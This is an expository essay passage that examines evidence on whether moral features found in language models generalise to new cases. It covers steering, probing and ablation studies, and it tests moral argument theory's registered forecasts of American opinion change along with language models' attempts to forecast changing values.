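Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find a direction for care, for example, they took a model's average activity on about 200 short scenarios involving care and subtracted its average activity on comparison scenarios, such as breaches of social convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. These posts were much messier than the scenarios and had not been used to build the directions. In the seven models with no conversational training, all 35 directions (five foundations per model) picked out the labelled posts better than chance.

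Some combinations separated the posts only slightly better than chance. Yu and colleagues guarantee that a labelled post outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They report each combination's result from the layer that separated the posts best, so the true figures are probably a little lower.

They next altered the features. While a network answered a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how much people care about each foundation, they added a multiple of one direction to its activity:

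new activity = old activity + α × direction

If the direction affects the answers, a positive α should raise the network's score for that foundation and a negative α should lower it. The scores moved this way, almost linearly, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The changes carried over to a questionnaire about general values and to a question about political ideology, where loyalty, authority and sanctity were associated with conservatism, as they are in surveys of people. Nobody had used those questions to build the directions, so they are a new test of the directions. But the association itself is hardly new information for the networks, because their training text contains a great deal by and about conservatives.

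Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, come closer to finding a feature for wrongness. They compared a network's average activity on 48 sentences about virtuous acts with its average on 48 sentences about harmful ones. The examples were extreme, such as smuggling clean water into a besieged city or setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. The resulting direction also correlated with people's average ratings of 464 other scenarios from five published papers.

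### New wording and new circumstances

A probe can score very well by learning how the test questions are phrased. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe to tell whether a question about an act asks the reader to apply a rule or to consider the outcome. It scored 100% on held-out questions built from the same templates. Shi then wrote 32 questions in fresh wording. The probe got 19 of them right, while a simple list of telltale words got 24. Tossing a coin for each question would get at least 19 right about one time in five.

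Shi also left out each of four story collections in turn during training and tested the probe on the missing one. This test was less demanding than it sounds, because the question templates, unlike the stories, had appeared in training. Accuracy was 90% or more on three of the collections but fell to 51.7% on the fourth, where both kinds of question began with the same words.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reports a similar weakness in features that had seemed to respond to moral content. In one small model, 91 such features responded mostly to the word "morally". Their average strength on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word changed from "morally" to "typically". On neutral prompts, such as those about the weather, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word became "morally".

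Changes of circumstance are a fairer test than changes of wording, since they can be morally relevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose. They changed one thing at a time, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the agent's own family. For each change they measured

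shift = P(break the rule, changed case) − P(break the rule, original case)

Nearly all of the 22 models tested moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size. People moved most when the victims were family (12 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8 points), whereas spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models.

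The survey also shows that agreement with people on familiar cases can be a poor guide to how well a model predicts their responses to unfamiliar ones. OpenHermes matched people's verdicts on only 35% of the original dilemmas, about what guessing among three categories would give. Yet its shifts correlated fairly well with people's, at 0.52 for the benefits and 0.61 for the suffering. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas, but its shifts in response to suffering were slightly negatively correlated with theirs. These correlations are rough because they come from only 20 dilemmas. Still, a researcher who had tested only the original dilemmas would have wrongly ranked Llama above OpenHermes at predicting how people respond to vivid suffering.

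The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, gave 100 moral scenarios to six OpenAI models. Average accuracy was 60.8% when the prompt called for four steps of reasoning and left the choice of ethical theory open, and between 53% and 54% under three other prompts. Accuracy varied even more between datasets. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on stories with one moral and one immoral action, but no model scored above 56.8% when it had to rate social situations on a five-point scale. A poor score on an unfamiliar case may therefore reflect the format of the question. Newer models may well do better on all of these tests.

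### Judgments without human labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to get moral judgments out of networks without showing them any human verdicts. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a few statements, such as that it is polite to quit a job with no notice, and labels each one true or false at random. It then adds and changes labels, mostly keeping changes that make each label easier for the network to predict from all the others, and removes contradictions.

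The algorithm's final labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time on a sample of 2,024 everyday judgments, in all four models tested. The smallest Llama model, before any conversational training, did barely better than chance when asked directly. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, the algorithm raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on commonsense questions from 67% to 96%. The same model improved less, from 49% to 60%, on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. The algorithm also reduced the error rate on 8,094 statements about the human rights of different groups to 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the untuned models and 9.9% for their chatbot versions.

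The search used no human labels, which rules out one way of accommodating the data. Accommodation through the training text is still possible. ETHICS has been public for years, and its longer commonsense cases came from a Reddit forum, so some of the questions may have been in a model's training text. The two benchmarks also overlap, because the collection of everyday judgments includes part of ETHICS. Most of the questions are about ordinary life, such as whether it is wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, so they are new cases of familiar kinds (grade 1).

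### Who marks the answers?

Whenever someone reports that a network got an unfamiliar moral case right, "right" means that its verdict matched people's. Alizadeh and colleagues kept human labels out of the search but needed them to calculate accuracy. Calculating accuracy on Cho and colleagues' 464 scenarios or on the ETHICS benchmark also requires human labels. For ETHICS, the benchmark's makers hired workers in the United States, Canada and Britain and threw out scenarios on which too many disagreed.

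Suppose a test scores features by their agreement with human verdicts, and people are mistaken about 10 of its 100 cases. A feature that tracked moral truth perfectly would score 90, while one that reproduced every human verdict, including the mistakes, would score 100. The test could show that the first feature was better only if people came to accept verdicts they had first rejected.

Sauter and Schirmer's family dilemmas raise the same problem. People are more willing to break a rule for their own relatives than for strangers. Some philosophers think this is right, because we owe more to our families, while others call it a bias. If it is a bias, a model whose judgments shifted less than people's would be more accurate, but it would score lower on correlation with human shifts.

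A high score on unfamiliar cases therefore directly shows only that the feature predicts people's moral judgments. A sociologist would expect the same of a feature that summarises the norms of the people who wrote the text and the labels.

### The pattern behind the judgments

A realist can answer that it matters how the feature predicts people's judgments. A table of memorised verdicts can't predict judgments about a new kind of case. If a single direction built from 96 sentences also predicts judgments about hundreds of scenarios by other authors, it probably captures what those judgments have in common. This resembles Hitchcock and Sober's argument about overfitting. Like measurements, individual moral opinions contain noise, which can come from inattention, self-interest or a badly worded question. The realist suggests that what remains without the noise is a response to the moral facts.

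However, the common pattern may lie in human psychology. Someone who learns English grammar from a few thousand sentences can judge new kinds of sentences because they have found the pattern behind speakers' judgments. Their success doesn't show that English grammar would exist without English speakers.

Cho and colleagues also built directions for grammaticality and price by the same method, which makes this comparison quite exact. The grammar direction separated correct from incorrect sentences in a new set. The price direction correlated at 0.77 with the retail prices of new objects in one model, even though prices depend on what people will pay. So a moral direction's success on new scenarios cannot, by itself, show that morality is independent of people.

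The pattern may not be specifically moral. The same model's ratings of an object's price followed the morality of the surrounding sentence more closely than they followed the actual price. On a scale from −10 to +10, the model rated a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar. People's ratings of grammar and morality for such sentences were almost unrelated.

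Liga and colleagues reached a similar result with short pairs of phrases, one better and one worse. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involved prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. Five people who did not know the study's purpose checked the categories, and the team wrote down its predictions before running any model on the new pairs. In each of 14 models, the team had already identified ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that strongly affected moral answers. Those heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on the model's answers for the moral pairs as for the others, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Without the word "morally", the share was also about the same for pairs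 in which nobody does anything right or wrong, such as winning or losing a raffle.

An expressivist might welcome this finding. If calling an act wrong expresses disapproval, we would expect one general mechanism of approval and disapproval to handle cruelty, bad manners and bad luck. But realists can accept the finding too. Many realists think there are facts about what is prudent or well supported by evidence, as well as about what is moral, and some think that right and wrong depend on what is good or bad for people. On that view, a network that learned about morality would also need to represent good and bad fortune. The finding does count against the simpler idea that a network contains a separate detector for moral wrongness.

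### From lying and theft to caged hens

Suppose researchers fit a feature to 1,000 labelled stories, half about lying and half about theft. They then test it on a practice that none of the stories mentions, keeping hens in cages too small to turn round in. The people marking the test think the practice is wrong.

| Test case | Closest training stories | What a correct score would be |
|---|---|---|
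| A farmer sells eggs from caged hens as free-range | Lies to customers | More of the same |
| A man takes a neighbour's hens out of their cage and sells them | Thefts | More of the same |
| A farmer openly keeps her own hens in tiny cages | None that fit | New in kind |
| A toyshop displays mechanical hens in tiny cages | None that fit | New in kind, if the score for wrongness is low |

The first two cases mention hens, but a concept of lying and theft is enough to judge them. The farmer in the third case deceives nobody and takes nothing that belongs to anyone else. If the feature gives her a high score for wrongness, it has generalized beyond its examples, perhaps because it responds to harm in general. The case with mechanical hens tests whether the feature is just reacting to the word "cage".

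Researchers also need to rule out simpler explanations, such as the feature responding only to unpleasant words. For example, a feature might pick out the farm that treats its hens worse in 84 of 100 pairs, when counting the unpleasant words in each description gives the right answer in 81. The researchers could then rewrite the descriptions so that both farms in each pair sound equally unpleasant. If the word count now gets only 50 pairs right, as guessing would, and the feature still gets about 84, the feature has passed a serious test.

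Even then the result would be new only relative to the 1,000 stories, since the text of the modern web, on which the network was trained, includes many attacks on battery farming, from Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) onwards. The vintage model talkie would be a better subject, because its training text ends in 1930, before battery cages were common. That text would still include plenty of general condemnation of cruelty to animals. Applying that condemnation to a new kind of cage would be real generalisation, but a thoughtful reader in 1930 could have done the same.

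### Which part of the network earned the credit?

So far the example has tested the feature's own score. Suppose the whole network, when asked, picks the worse farm in 90 of the 100 pairs. To find out whether the feature contributed to this, researchers can remove it by subtracting the part of the network's activity that lies along its direction, which has length 1:

new activity = old activity − (old activity · direction) × direction

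If the network still gets 90 pairs right without the feature, the feature deserves no credit for that success. The same is true of Zeus in Alai's theory of rain, which forecasts just as well without him. If the network gets only 62 pairs right without the feature, but 89 when a random direction is removed instead, it needed the feature for 28 of the 40 pairs by which it beat guessing. The comparison with a random direction is important because any interference may do some damage. A check on unrelated tasks is also important, because a network that can no longer process text will get moral cases wrong too.

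Without this step, we could credit the success to any pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers, and a probe can usually find one. Liga and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of their ten heads to tell whether a phrase was a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. It was right 83% of the time. The same kind of classifier did equally well on the output of ten heads chosen at random, so the information was available almost everywhere, whether or not a given head affected the verdict.

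Yu and colleagues showed that adding a direction changes the network's answers, which is weaker than showing that the network relies on that direction. Similarly, moving a clock's hands changes the time it shows, even though the hands don't keep the time. Reblitz-Richardson tried both adding and removing directions but did not compare them with random ones, and describes the results as preliminary.

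Liga and colleagues ran the best removal experiment so far, on the ten heads they had identified. Using 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, they measured how much more favourably each model rated the acceptable scenarios than the unacceptable ones. Replacing the output of the ten heads with its average shrank this difference by 37% to 39% in the typical model, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. These heads clearly contribute to the models' moral judgments, but they also handle non-moral cases such as the forgotten tents and raffles. When the researchers instead removed a direction tied specifically to moral words, the preference for the better phrase in the moral pairs fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models they tried. At present, the parts of a network that most affect its moral judgments are not specific to morality, and removing the parts that are specific to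 it has little effect.

Cho and colleagues found that removing their direction had no reliable effect on the networks' moral ratings. They then reversed it, so that activity that had pointed towards virtue pointed towards harm. In one model, this lowered the correlation between the network's ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 but barely changed ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals. The direction can evidently influence moral ratings, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for them.

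A defender of the feature could reply that the network has a backup. If two directions carry the same information, removing only one of them changes nothing, but that doesn't show that neither contributed. Researchers can test this by removing both, or by removing one direction after another until no probe can recover the verdict. But the realist's argument depended on a compact feature that captures what many judgments have in common. If accuracy falls only after researchers have removed hundreds of directions, it depends on all of them together, and it is much less clear that the network has found a simple pattern.

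## Can a theory forecast which moral opinions will spread?

A correct forecast of moral change would be grade 3 on the scale of novelty. The best evidence that such forecasts are possible comes from surveys, not neural networks. A research group centred on the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm asks people which arguments support each side of a moral issue, then uses the answers to forecast which side will gain support. The group gives each opinion a single number, much as a moral feature gives one to each act, so we can ask here too what the number predicts and how novel the prediction is.

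### Why some opinions should gain ground

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed moral argument theory in 2015 to explain why public opinion on moral issues tends to become more liberal. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, base it on four assumptions:

1. People hear arguments for different moral opinions, from each other or from the media.
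2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone. Arguments about authority, loyalty and purity matter only to conservatives.
3. People broadly agree about which kinds of argument can justify which opinion.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument that matters to them.

For example, supporters of same-sex marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents appeal to purity and authority. Liberals who hear both sides will mostly move towards support. Conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive, but as more liberals come to support same-sex marriage, conservatives hear the case for it more often and begin to move towards support too.

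Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, put this into equations. Let L and C be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, and P the share of the whole population. In each step of time:

change in L = k × [(1 − L) × P − (1 − a) × L × (1 − P)]

change in C = k × (P − C)

Here k combines how often people hear arguments and how easily a suitable argument persuades them, and a is the size of the opinion's advantage, from 0 to 1. Suppose half of each group holds the opinion, k is 0.1 and a is 0.4. In the first step, support among liberals rises by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.01, or one percentage point, while support among conservatives stays the same. After that, P is larger than C, so support among conservatives starts to rise too. According to Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2024), in *A cultural evolution theory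 for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions*, some political scientists had already suggested a pattern like this, in which support follows an S-shaped curve among liberals and a similar but later one among conservatives.

### Measuring argument advantage

Argument advantage is how much better one side of an issue can be justified by appeals to harm, fairness and liberty than the other side. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) measured it for 98 questions, such as whether people favour the death penalty for murderers, from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American opinion since 1972. Each of the 568 participants answered some of the questions and ticked the arguments that supported their answer, from a list with one argument of each kind, such as "someone acts unfairly". They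 then ticked the arguments they would expect from someone who had given the opposite answer.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions*, calculate an opinion's argument advantage from four kinds of argument: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. In their example, a participant thinks that fairness and harm support "yes" and only liberty supports "no", so the advantage of "yes" for that participant is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The opinion's argument advantage is the average over participants and lies between −1 and 1.

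Liberals and conservatives gave almost the same scores. Their agreement was 0.93 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and two groups with identical views would have reached only about 0.94 with samples of this size. Argument advantage therefore measures more than respondents' own opinions, because people can recognise the arguments for an opinion they reject. However, Eriksson and colleagues report that whether an opinion has the advantage predicts extremely well whether it is more popular among liberals or among conservatives.

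### From arguments to percentages

The forecasting formula uses the logit of an opinion's support, ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the share of people who hold the opinion. This keeps forecasts of support between 0% and 100%.

logit(future support) = logit(present support) + (α + β × argument advantage) × years

To find α and β, Strimling and colleagues calculated how fast each opinion had been changing and fitted a straight line relating that speed to the opinion's argument advantage. With data up to 2018, they got α = 0.00 and β = 0.24. Support for an opinion with no argument advantage should therefore stay constant.

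Suppose that 60% of people with a view on assisted dying supported it in 2018, and that its argument advantage is 0.25.

- The logit of 0.60 is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405.
- The yearly drift is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06.
- After three years the logit is 0.405 + 0.18 = 0.585, which is 64% support.
- After twelve years it is 0.405 + 0.72 = 1.125, which is 75% support.

The same drift would take an opinion with 95% support to only 96% in three years, because few people are left to persuade.

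The obvious alternative is to assume that each opinion will keep moving as it has in the past. That requires estimating a separate speed for every opinion from a few noisy polls, whereas the argument formula has only two adjustable numbers for all of them. If the theory is right, its forecasts should suffer less from overfitting, and the difference should be clearest over long periods, as the effects of errors in the speeds accumulate.

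### Forecasting 2018 from 2010

Strimling and colleagues first tested the formula on past data. They forecast 2018 support for 63 moral opinions, using GSS data only up to an earlier year to set α and β. To score a forecast, they squared the difference between predicted and actual support, in percentage points, for each opinion and averaged the results. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast of 2018 made from | Argument advantage | No change | Past trend |
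|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19.9 | 44.9 | 27.8 |
| 2012 | 25.1 | 44.7 | 27.8 |
| 2014 | 15.5 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 6.5 |

For forecasts starting from 2010, the typical miss (the square root of the error) was 4.5 points using argument advantage, 5.3 using trends and 6.7 assuming no change. For forecasts starting from 2016, argument advantage and trends did equally well. We would expect this if the formula captures a slow, steady pressure on opinion.

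But nobody could have made the 2010 forecast in 2010. The theory dates from 2015, and the group did not publish its way of scoring arguments until 2019. Vartanova and colleagues give no date for their survey, but they cite GSS data up to 2018 and submitted their article in January 2021, so they must have collected the scores years after 2010. By then the participants had lived through much of the change the scores are supposed to predict. Perhaps fewer Americans thought of same-sex marriage as a matter of fairness in 2010. If the campaign for same-sex marriage taught them to see it that way, the high argument advantage for same-sex marriage is partly a result of the campaign's success.

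Strimling and colleagues assume that argument advantages are stable over time, and acknowledge in the 2025 paper that nobody has tested this directly. They point out that American opinion trends have been steady, as the theory predicts if the advantages are stable. That reasoning assumes the theory the forecasts are meant to test. The close agreement between younger and older participants is slightly better evidence, but they all answered around the same time. Scoring the arguments in newspapers and speeches from 2010 would be a more direct check.

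Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, point out that people who "predict" past events know what else happened in the meantime, so such tests assess their explanations more than their predictions. Strimling and Eriksson knew that American opinion had become more liberal, because they set out to explain that change. Their theory also implies how much faster some opinions moved than others, which is more impressive. The 2018 results are use-novel for α and β, which came only from earlier data, but not clearly for the argument scores or the theory itself.

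### A forecast made in advance

The next test avoided these problems. Strimling and colleagues registered forecasts for 102 opinions before the next GSS data came out, and said in advance that the theory would succeed if its forecasts were closer to the results than a forecast of no change.

The survey organisation had planned to interview people in person in the spring of 2020, but because of the pandemic it collected the data between December 2020 and May 2021, mostly online. Strimling and colleagues extended their forecasts from two years to three to match the delay. The response rate also fell from 60% to 17%, so some of the change they observed may reflect only who chose to reply.

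The new survey included 60 of the 102 opinions. The first two rows of the table give the published errors, and the last row is calculated from them.

| Opinions in 2021 | Argument advantage | No change | Past trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 29.7 |
| 46 kept in a later analysis | 15.7 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| 14 left out of that analysis | about 76 | about 70 | about 67 |

The theory succeeded by the registered standard. It beat the forecast of no change by more than sampling error would explain, but the difference was small, with a typical error of 5.5 points instead of 5.7. It only matched the forecast from past trends, as Strimling and colleagues had expected over such a short period. Extending a trend is ordinary induction, so by Musgrave's rule the size of the theory's errors does not count as a novel success.

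The theory did somewhat better on direction. It correctly predicted which way 68% of the 60 opinions would move, compared with 60% for past trends. Random guessing would do as well as the theory about three times in a thousand if the opinions were independent. They are not, because they cover only 21 themes, and several are about free speech or abortion.

A coin flip is also too weak a baseline. The side with the argument advantage is usually the more liberal one, so a rule that the liberal side always gains would have given nearly the same predictions about direction. Strimling and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with that rule. The theory's distinctive claim is that opinions with a larger argument advantage should spread faster. The theory explained 13% of the variation in how much opinions changed, compared with 11% for past trends.

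### The 14 missing opinions

Strimling and colleagues also report much better results after leaving out 14 opinions, a choice they made once the data had arrived. The theory then got the direction right in 76% of cases and explained 39% of the variation. The researchers reasoned that the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 had caused sudden shifts in opinion about police violence, the treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who want military rule. The theory is about gradual change and does not try to predict such shifts.

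This explanation is reasonable, and they kept at least one large miss, the question about spanking children, on which opinion moved by about 12 points and the forecast was off by nearly 10. But on the 14 excluded opinions, the theory did worse than both of its rivals and got the direction right for only 6. Its worst results were on free speech for supporters of military rule, where opinion moved by about 11 points, largely against the forecast.

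Defenders of almost any theory of gradual change could excuse its failures in this way, since some dramatic event happens in most years. Registering a forecast is meant to prevent this kind of accommodation, so 68% is the figure to rely on. The 76% would count as a prediction only if Strimling and colleagues had said beforehand what sort of event justifies leaving an opinion out.

Later surveys could test their explanation. If those shifts were temporary, the 14 opinions should gradually return to their forecast paths. Strimling and colleagues published forecasts for every second year up to 2030, and expected that from 2022 argument advantage would predict clearly better than past trends. The GSS has since released results for 2022 and 2024, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of the forecasts with these results. An undated policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies,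 where the forecasters work, recommends the method to governments and marketers but reports only the 2021 results. Not all the newer data will be favourable, since American acceptance of same-sex relations had fallen by 2024, while the theory predicts that it will keep rising.

The 2021 forecast is the best example so far of a measured moral quantity predicting later moral opinion. The theory, the scores and the constants were all in place before anyone could compare them with the results, so the success is both temporally novel and use-novel. It is a modest success, but it clearly belongs at grade 3.

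### How well do experts forecast?

Many experts fail to beat even a forecast of no change. Grossmann and colleagues ran two forecasting tournaments for social scientists during the same disrupted period. In the first, 86 teams forecast monthly figures for the United States from May 2020 to April 2021. They could choose from 12 series, including life satisfaction, support for each political party, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. In the second, six months later, 120 teams used more recent data to forecast the remaining six months.

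The tournaments compared the social scientists' forecasts with three simple methods: assuming a return to the historical average, projecting a straight line, and using a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds changes drawn at random from the past. The social scientists did significantly better than all three methods in only one of the 12 series in the first tournament and five in the second. In the first tournament, they were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had published research on the subject, used simpler models and relied on earlier data.

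We can't compare the scores directly, because the tournaments mostly covered things other than moral opinions and looked at most a year ahead. The tournaments do make it less disappointing that the argument formula only matched past trends, since simple projections are hard to beat over short periods. The formula is also simple and calibrated on past data, both of which helped in the tournaments. Its advantage was clearest over periods of four years or more, which neither the tournaments nor the 2021 forecast covers.

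### Ninety-four societies

The 2025 study tests the theory over a much wider area. Strimling and colleagues took 33 moral issues from international surveys that began in the 1980s and estimated how fast opinion on each had changed across 94 societies. They measured argument advantage with a new survey of 965 people in the United States and Greece. The two countries' scores agreed almost perfectly (0.96).

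Argument advantage had a correlation of 0.63 with the speed of change, so it accounts for about 40% of the differences in speed between issues. The study's registered analyses, which used only issues and societies with complete data, gave correlations of 0.87 for ten issues in one group of surveys and 0.54 for 15 issues in another, with wide margins of error. The table shows some successes and failures, with change measured in logits per decade. A change of 0.64 would take support from 25% to 39% in ten years.

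| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Parents can be justified in beating their children | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −0.38 |

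The theory fails most clearly on immigration. Arguments about fairness and harm favour equal rights for immigrants, but support for those rights fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration made people worry about its economic and social effects, which a list of moral arguments does not capture. They don't discuss the result on beating children, which also goes against the theory, though only 35 societies had data on it.

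Scoring opinions by appeals to authority, loyalty and purity instead gave a correlation of −0.65. The side with fewer arguments from harm, fairness and liberty tends to have more of these appeals, so the second score is nearly the reverse of the first, and the negative correlation does not mean that such appeals drive people away. It does count against the idea that opinions spread simply because people can think of more arguments of any kind for them.

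None of these results is temporally novel, because the changes had already happened when Strimling and colleagues collected the argument scores. However, the group had previously tested the theory's account of opinion change only on the United States and Britain, so data from the other societies are largely use-novel. The researchers also fixed the main analysis before they had the scores, so they could not choose the set of issues that gave the best correlation. The study therefore shows that the pattern holds widely, but not that anyone could have used it to predict these changes before they happened.

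### Do the arguments cause the change?

Eriksson and colleagues consider the successful forecasts strong evidence that argument advantage helps to cause opinion change. But a forecast can succeed without the right explanation, as with Alai's Zeus theory of rain. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that as societies become richer and safer, people care less about economic security and more about self-expression and individual rights. If so, opinions that fit those values would spread even if nobody argued about them. Those opinions would also tend to have an argument advantage, so the formula would still predict their spread. Strimling and colleagues say they know of no one who has used Inglehart's theory to predict how fast opinion on each issue will move.

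An experiment gives more direct evidence about arguments. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked Americans how much they agreed with nine moral and political claims, on a scale from −100 to 100, and asked them again about a week later. Before the second round, one group read a short harm- or fairness-based argument for each claim. Another group read arguments based on authority, loyalty or purity, and a third read no arguments. The analysis covered 375 people.

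Compared with people who read nothing, liberals moved about 9 points towards the claims after reading arguments about harm or fairness. After reading arguments about authority, loyalty or purity, they moved 2 points away, which could easily be due to chance. Conservatives moved 9 points towards the claims after the first kind of argument and 8 after the second. The theory assumes this asymmetry. However, people gave their second ratings right after reading the arguments, so the experiment did not measure whether the changes lasted, as they would have to in order to produce a trend that runs for decades.

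If arguments drive the change in opinion, people who talk about politics more should also be further along in that change. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with two American surveys covering about 22,000 people. Liberals who often discussed politics were more likely to hold liberal opinions than liberals who seldom did, and the difference was larger on issues with a larger argument advantage. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference. Inglehart's theory gives no obvious reason to expect this pattern. But the surveys cannot show whether the discussion or the opinions came first, and liberals with strongly liberal opinions may enjoy talking about politics more.

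## Can language models forecast moral change?

The argument formula uses only each opinion's present support and its argument advantage. A language model's training text contains much more that could help with a forecast, including old polls, histories of earlier reforms and arguments about right and wrong. Since 2024 several research groups have tested whether language models can use this material to predict how people's values change.

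Language models' forecasts of moral change can easily look better than they are. A model may have learned the outcome from its training text. Opinions also change slowly, so even repeating the latest figure usually gives a fairly close forecast.

### Nine centuries of text

The first large project of this kind was *ProgressGym*, a set of models and tests that Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built from 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They worried that AI systems trained on today's opinions would help preserve today's moral mistakes, and wanted to train systems that anticipate moral progress instead. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on text from that century. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each century.

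Qiu and colleagues measure a model's values by asking it 5,104 questions. Some are dilemmas in which the model must break one moral rule to keep another. Others come from two questionnaires, one about moral foundations and one about worldviews. The probabilities of the model's answers are averaged into 19 numbers, and the cosine between two models' lists measures how similar their values are.

In the forecasting task, a separate AI system goes through the centuries in order. At each step it learns which responses the model for that century prefers, and researchers then compare its values with those of all nine centuries. The scoring rule gives extra weight to later ones:

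score = sum over steps n and centuries m of the highest similarity between the system at step n and any century from m onwards

Suppose there were only three centuries, and at one step the system's similarity to them was 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. That step would add 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0 to the score. If the similarities were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the last century would be the best match all three times, and the step would add 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7.

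Qiu and colleagues compared systems that adopted the current century's preferences with systems trained on an extrapolation of how preferences had been changing. They used two standard training methods. Direct preference optimisation trains a system directly on pairs of better and worse responses, while reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to score responses.

| Best score on the forecasting task | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
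|---|---|---|
| Follow the current century | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Extrapolate | 31.3 | 29.5 |

Extrapolation helped with reinforcement learning, but the system with the best score did not extrapolate. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflect changes in values only to a limited extent. If the models for neighbouring centuries give similar answers, following present values will score about as well as predicting future ones.

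One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already been trained on the modern web. The model for the 13th century was therefore built on text full of 21st-century opinions, and further training on old text does not reliably remove their influence. Vintage language models largely avoid this problem. ProgressGym also compares models only with other models. Surveys are a better standard because they record people's answers, although they go back decades rather than centuries.

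### Sixteen American opinions

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct forecast the 2024 results for 16 items in the General Social Survey (GSS) from figures up to 2010. The items include abortion, the death penalty, legal marijuana, government spending and trust in other people. The forecasts missed by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. They got the direction right for 14 of the 16 items. The exceptions were opposition to the death penalty, which rose 8 points when the model had forecast a small fall, and the share of people who call themselves liberal, which stayed at 29%.

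This may not count as a success at grade 3 on the scale of novelty, because the model's training text runs to September 2021. That text covers 11 of the 14 years and includes news reports about the growing support for legal marijuana.

Simple rules also do well on these items. The answer coded as liberal gained ground on 13 of the 15 items that moved, so always predicting a liberal gain would have got only one fewer direction right than the model. Adding 8 points to every 2010 figure would have given an average error of 6.1, slightly lower than the model's. Nobody in 2010 could have known to add 8 points, but the model was trained on text from 2021, which contained plenty of evidence that American opinion had become more liberal.

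When the model is wrong, it mostly predicts too little change. Support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, and the model forecast 46%. The share of people who think the country spends too little on racial issues rose from 34% to 51%, and the model forecast 37%. If the model was recalling later polls, it recalled them inaccurately, but its training text may still have indicated which way opinion was moving.

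### The fall that GPT-4o missed

A cleaner test used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, to forecast two results of the 2024 survey. Interviews for that survey began in April 2024. For the first forecast, the prompt listed the share of Americans who said same-sex relations were not wrong at all, from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o forecast 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance of a figure between 66% and 72%, but the survey found 55%. For the second, GPT-4o forecast 73% support for legal marijuana, and the survey found 68.5%.

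GPT-4o's forecast on same-sex relations was off by 14 points, about twice the error it would have made by repeating the 2021 figure. A straight line through the last three figures in the prompt, for 2010, 2018 and 2021, gives 68% for 2024, almost the same as GPT-4o's forecast. A line through all six figures gives 61%, much closer to the result. The model appears to have done little more than extend the recent rise.

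Other opinions moved differently over the same period:

| Opinion (% of Americans) | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 57 | 62 | 61 | 55 |
| Sex before marriage is not wrong at all | 62 | 66 | 69 | 65 |
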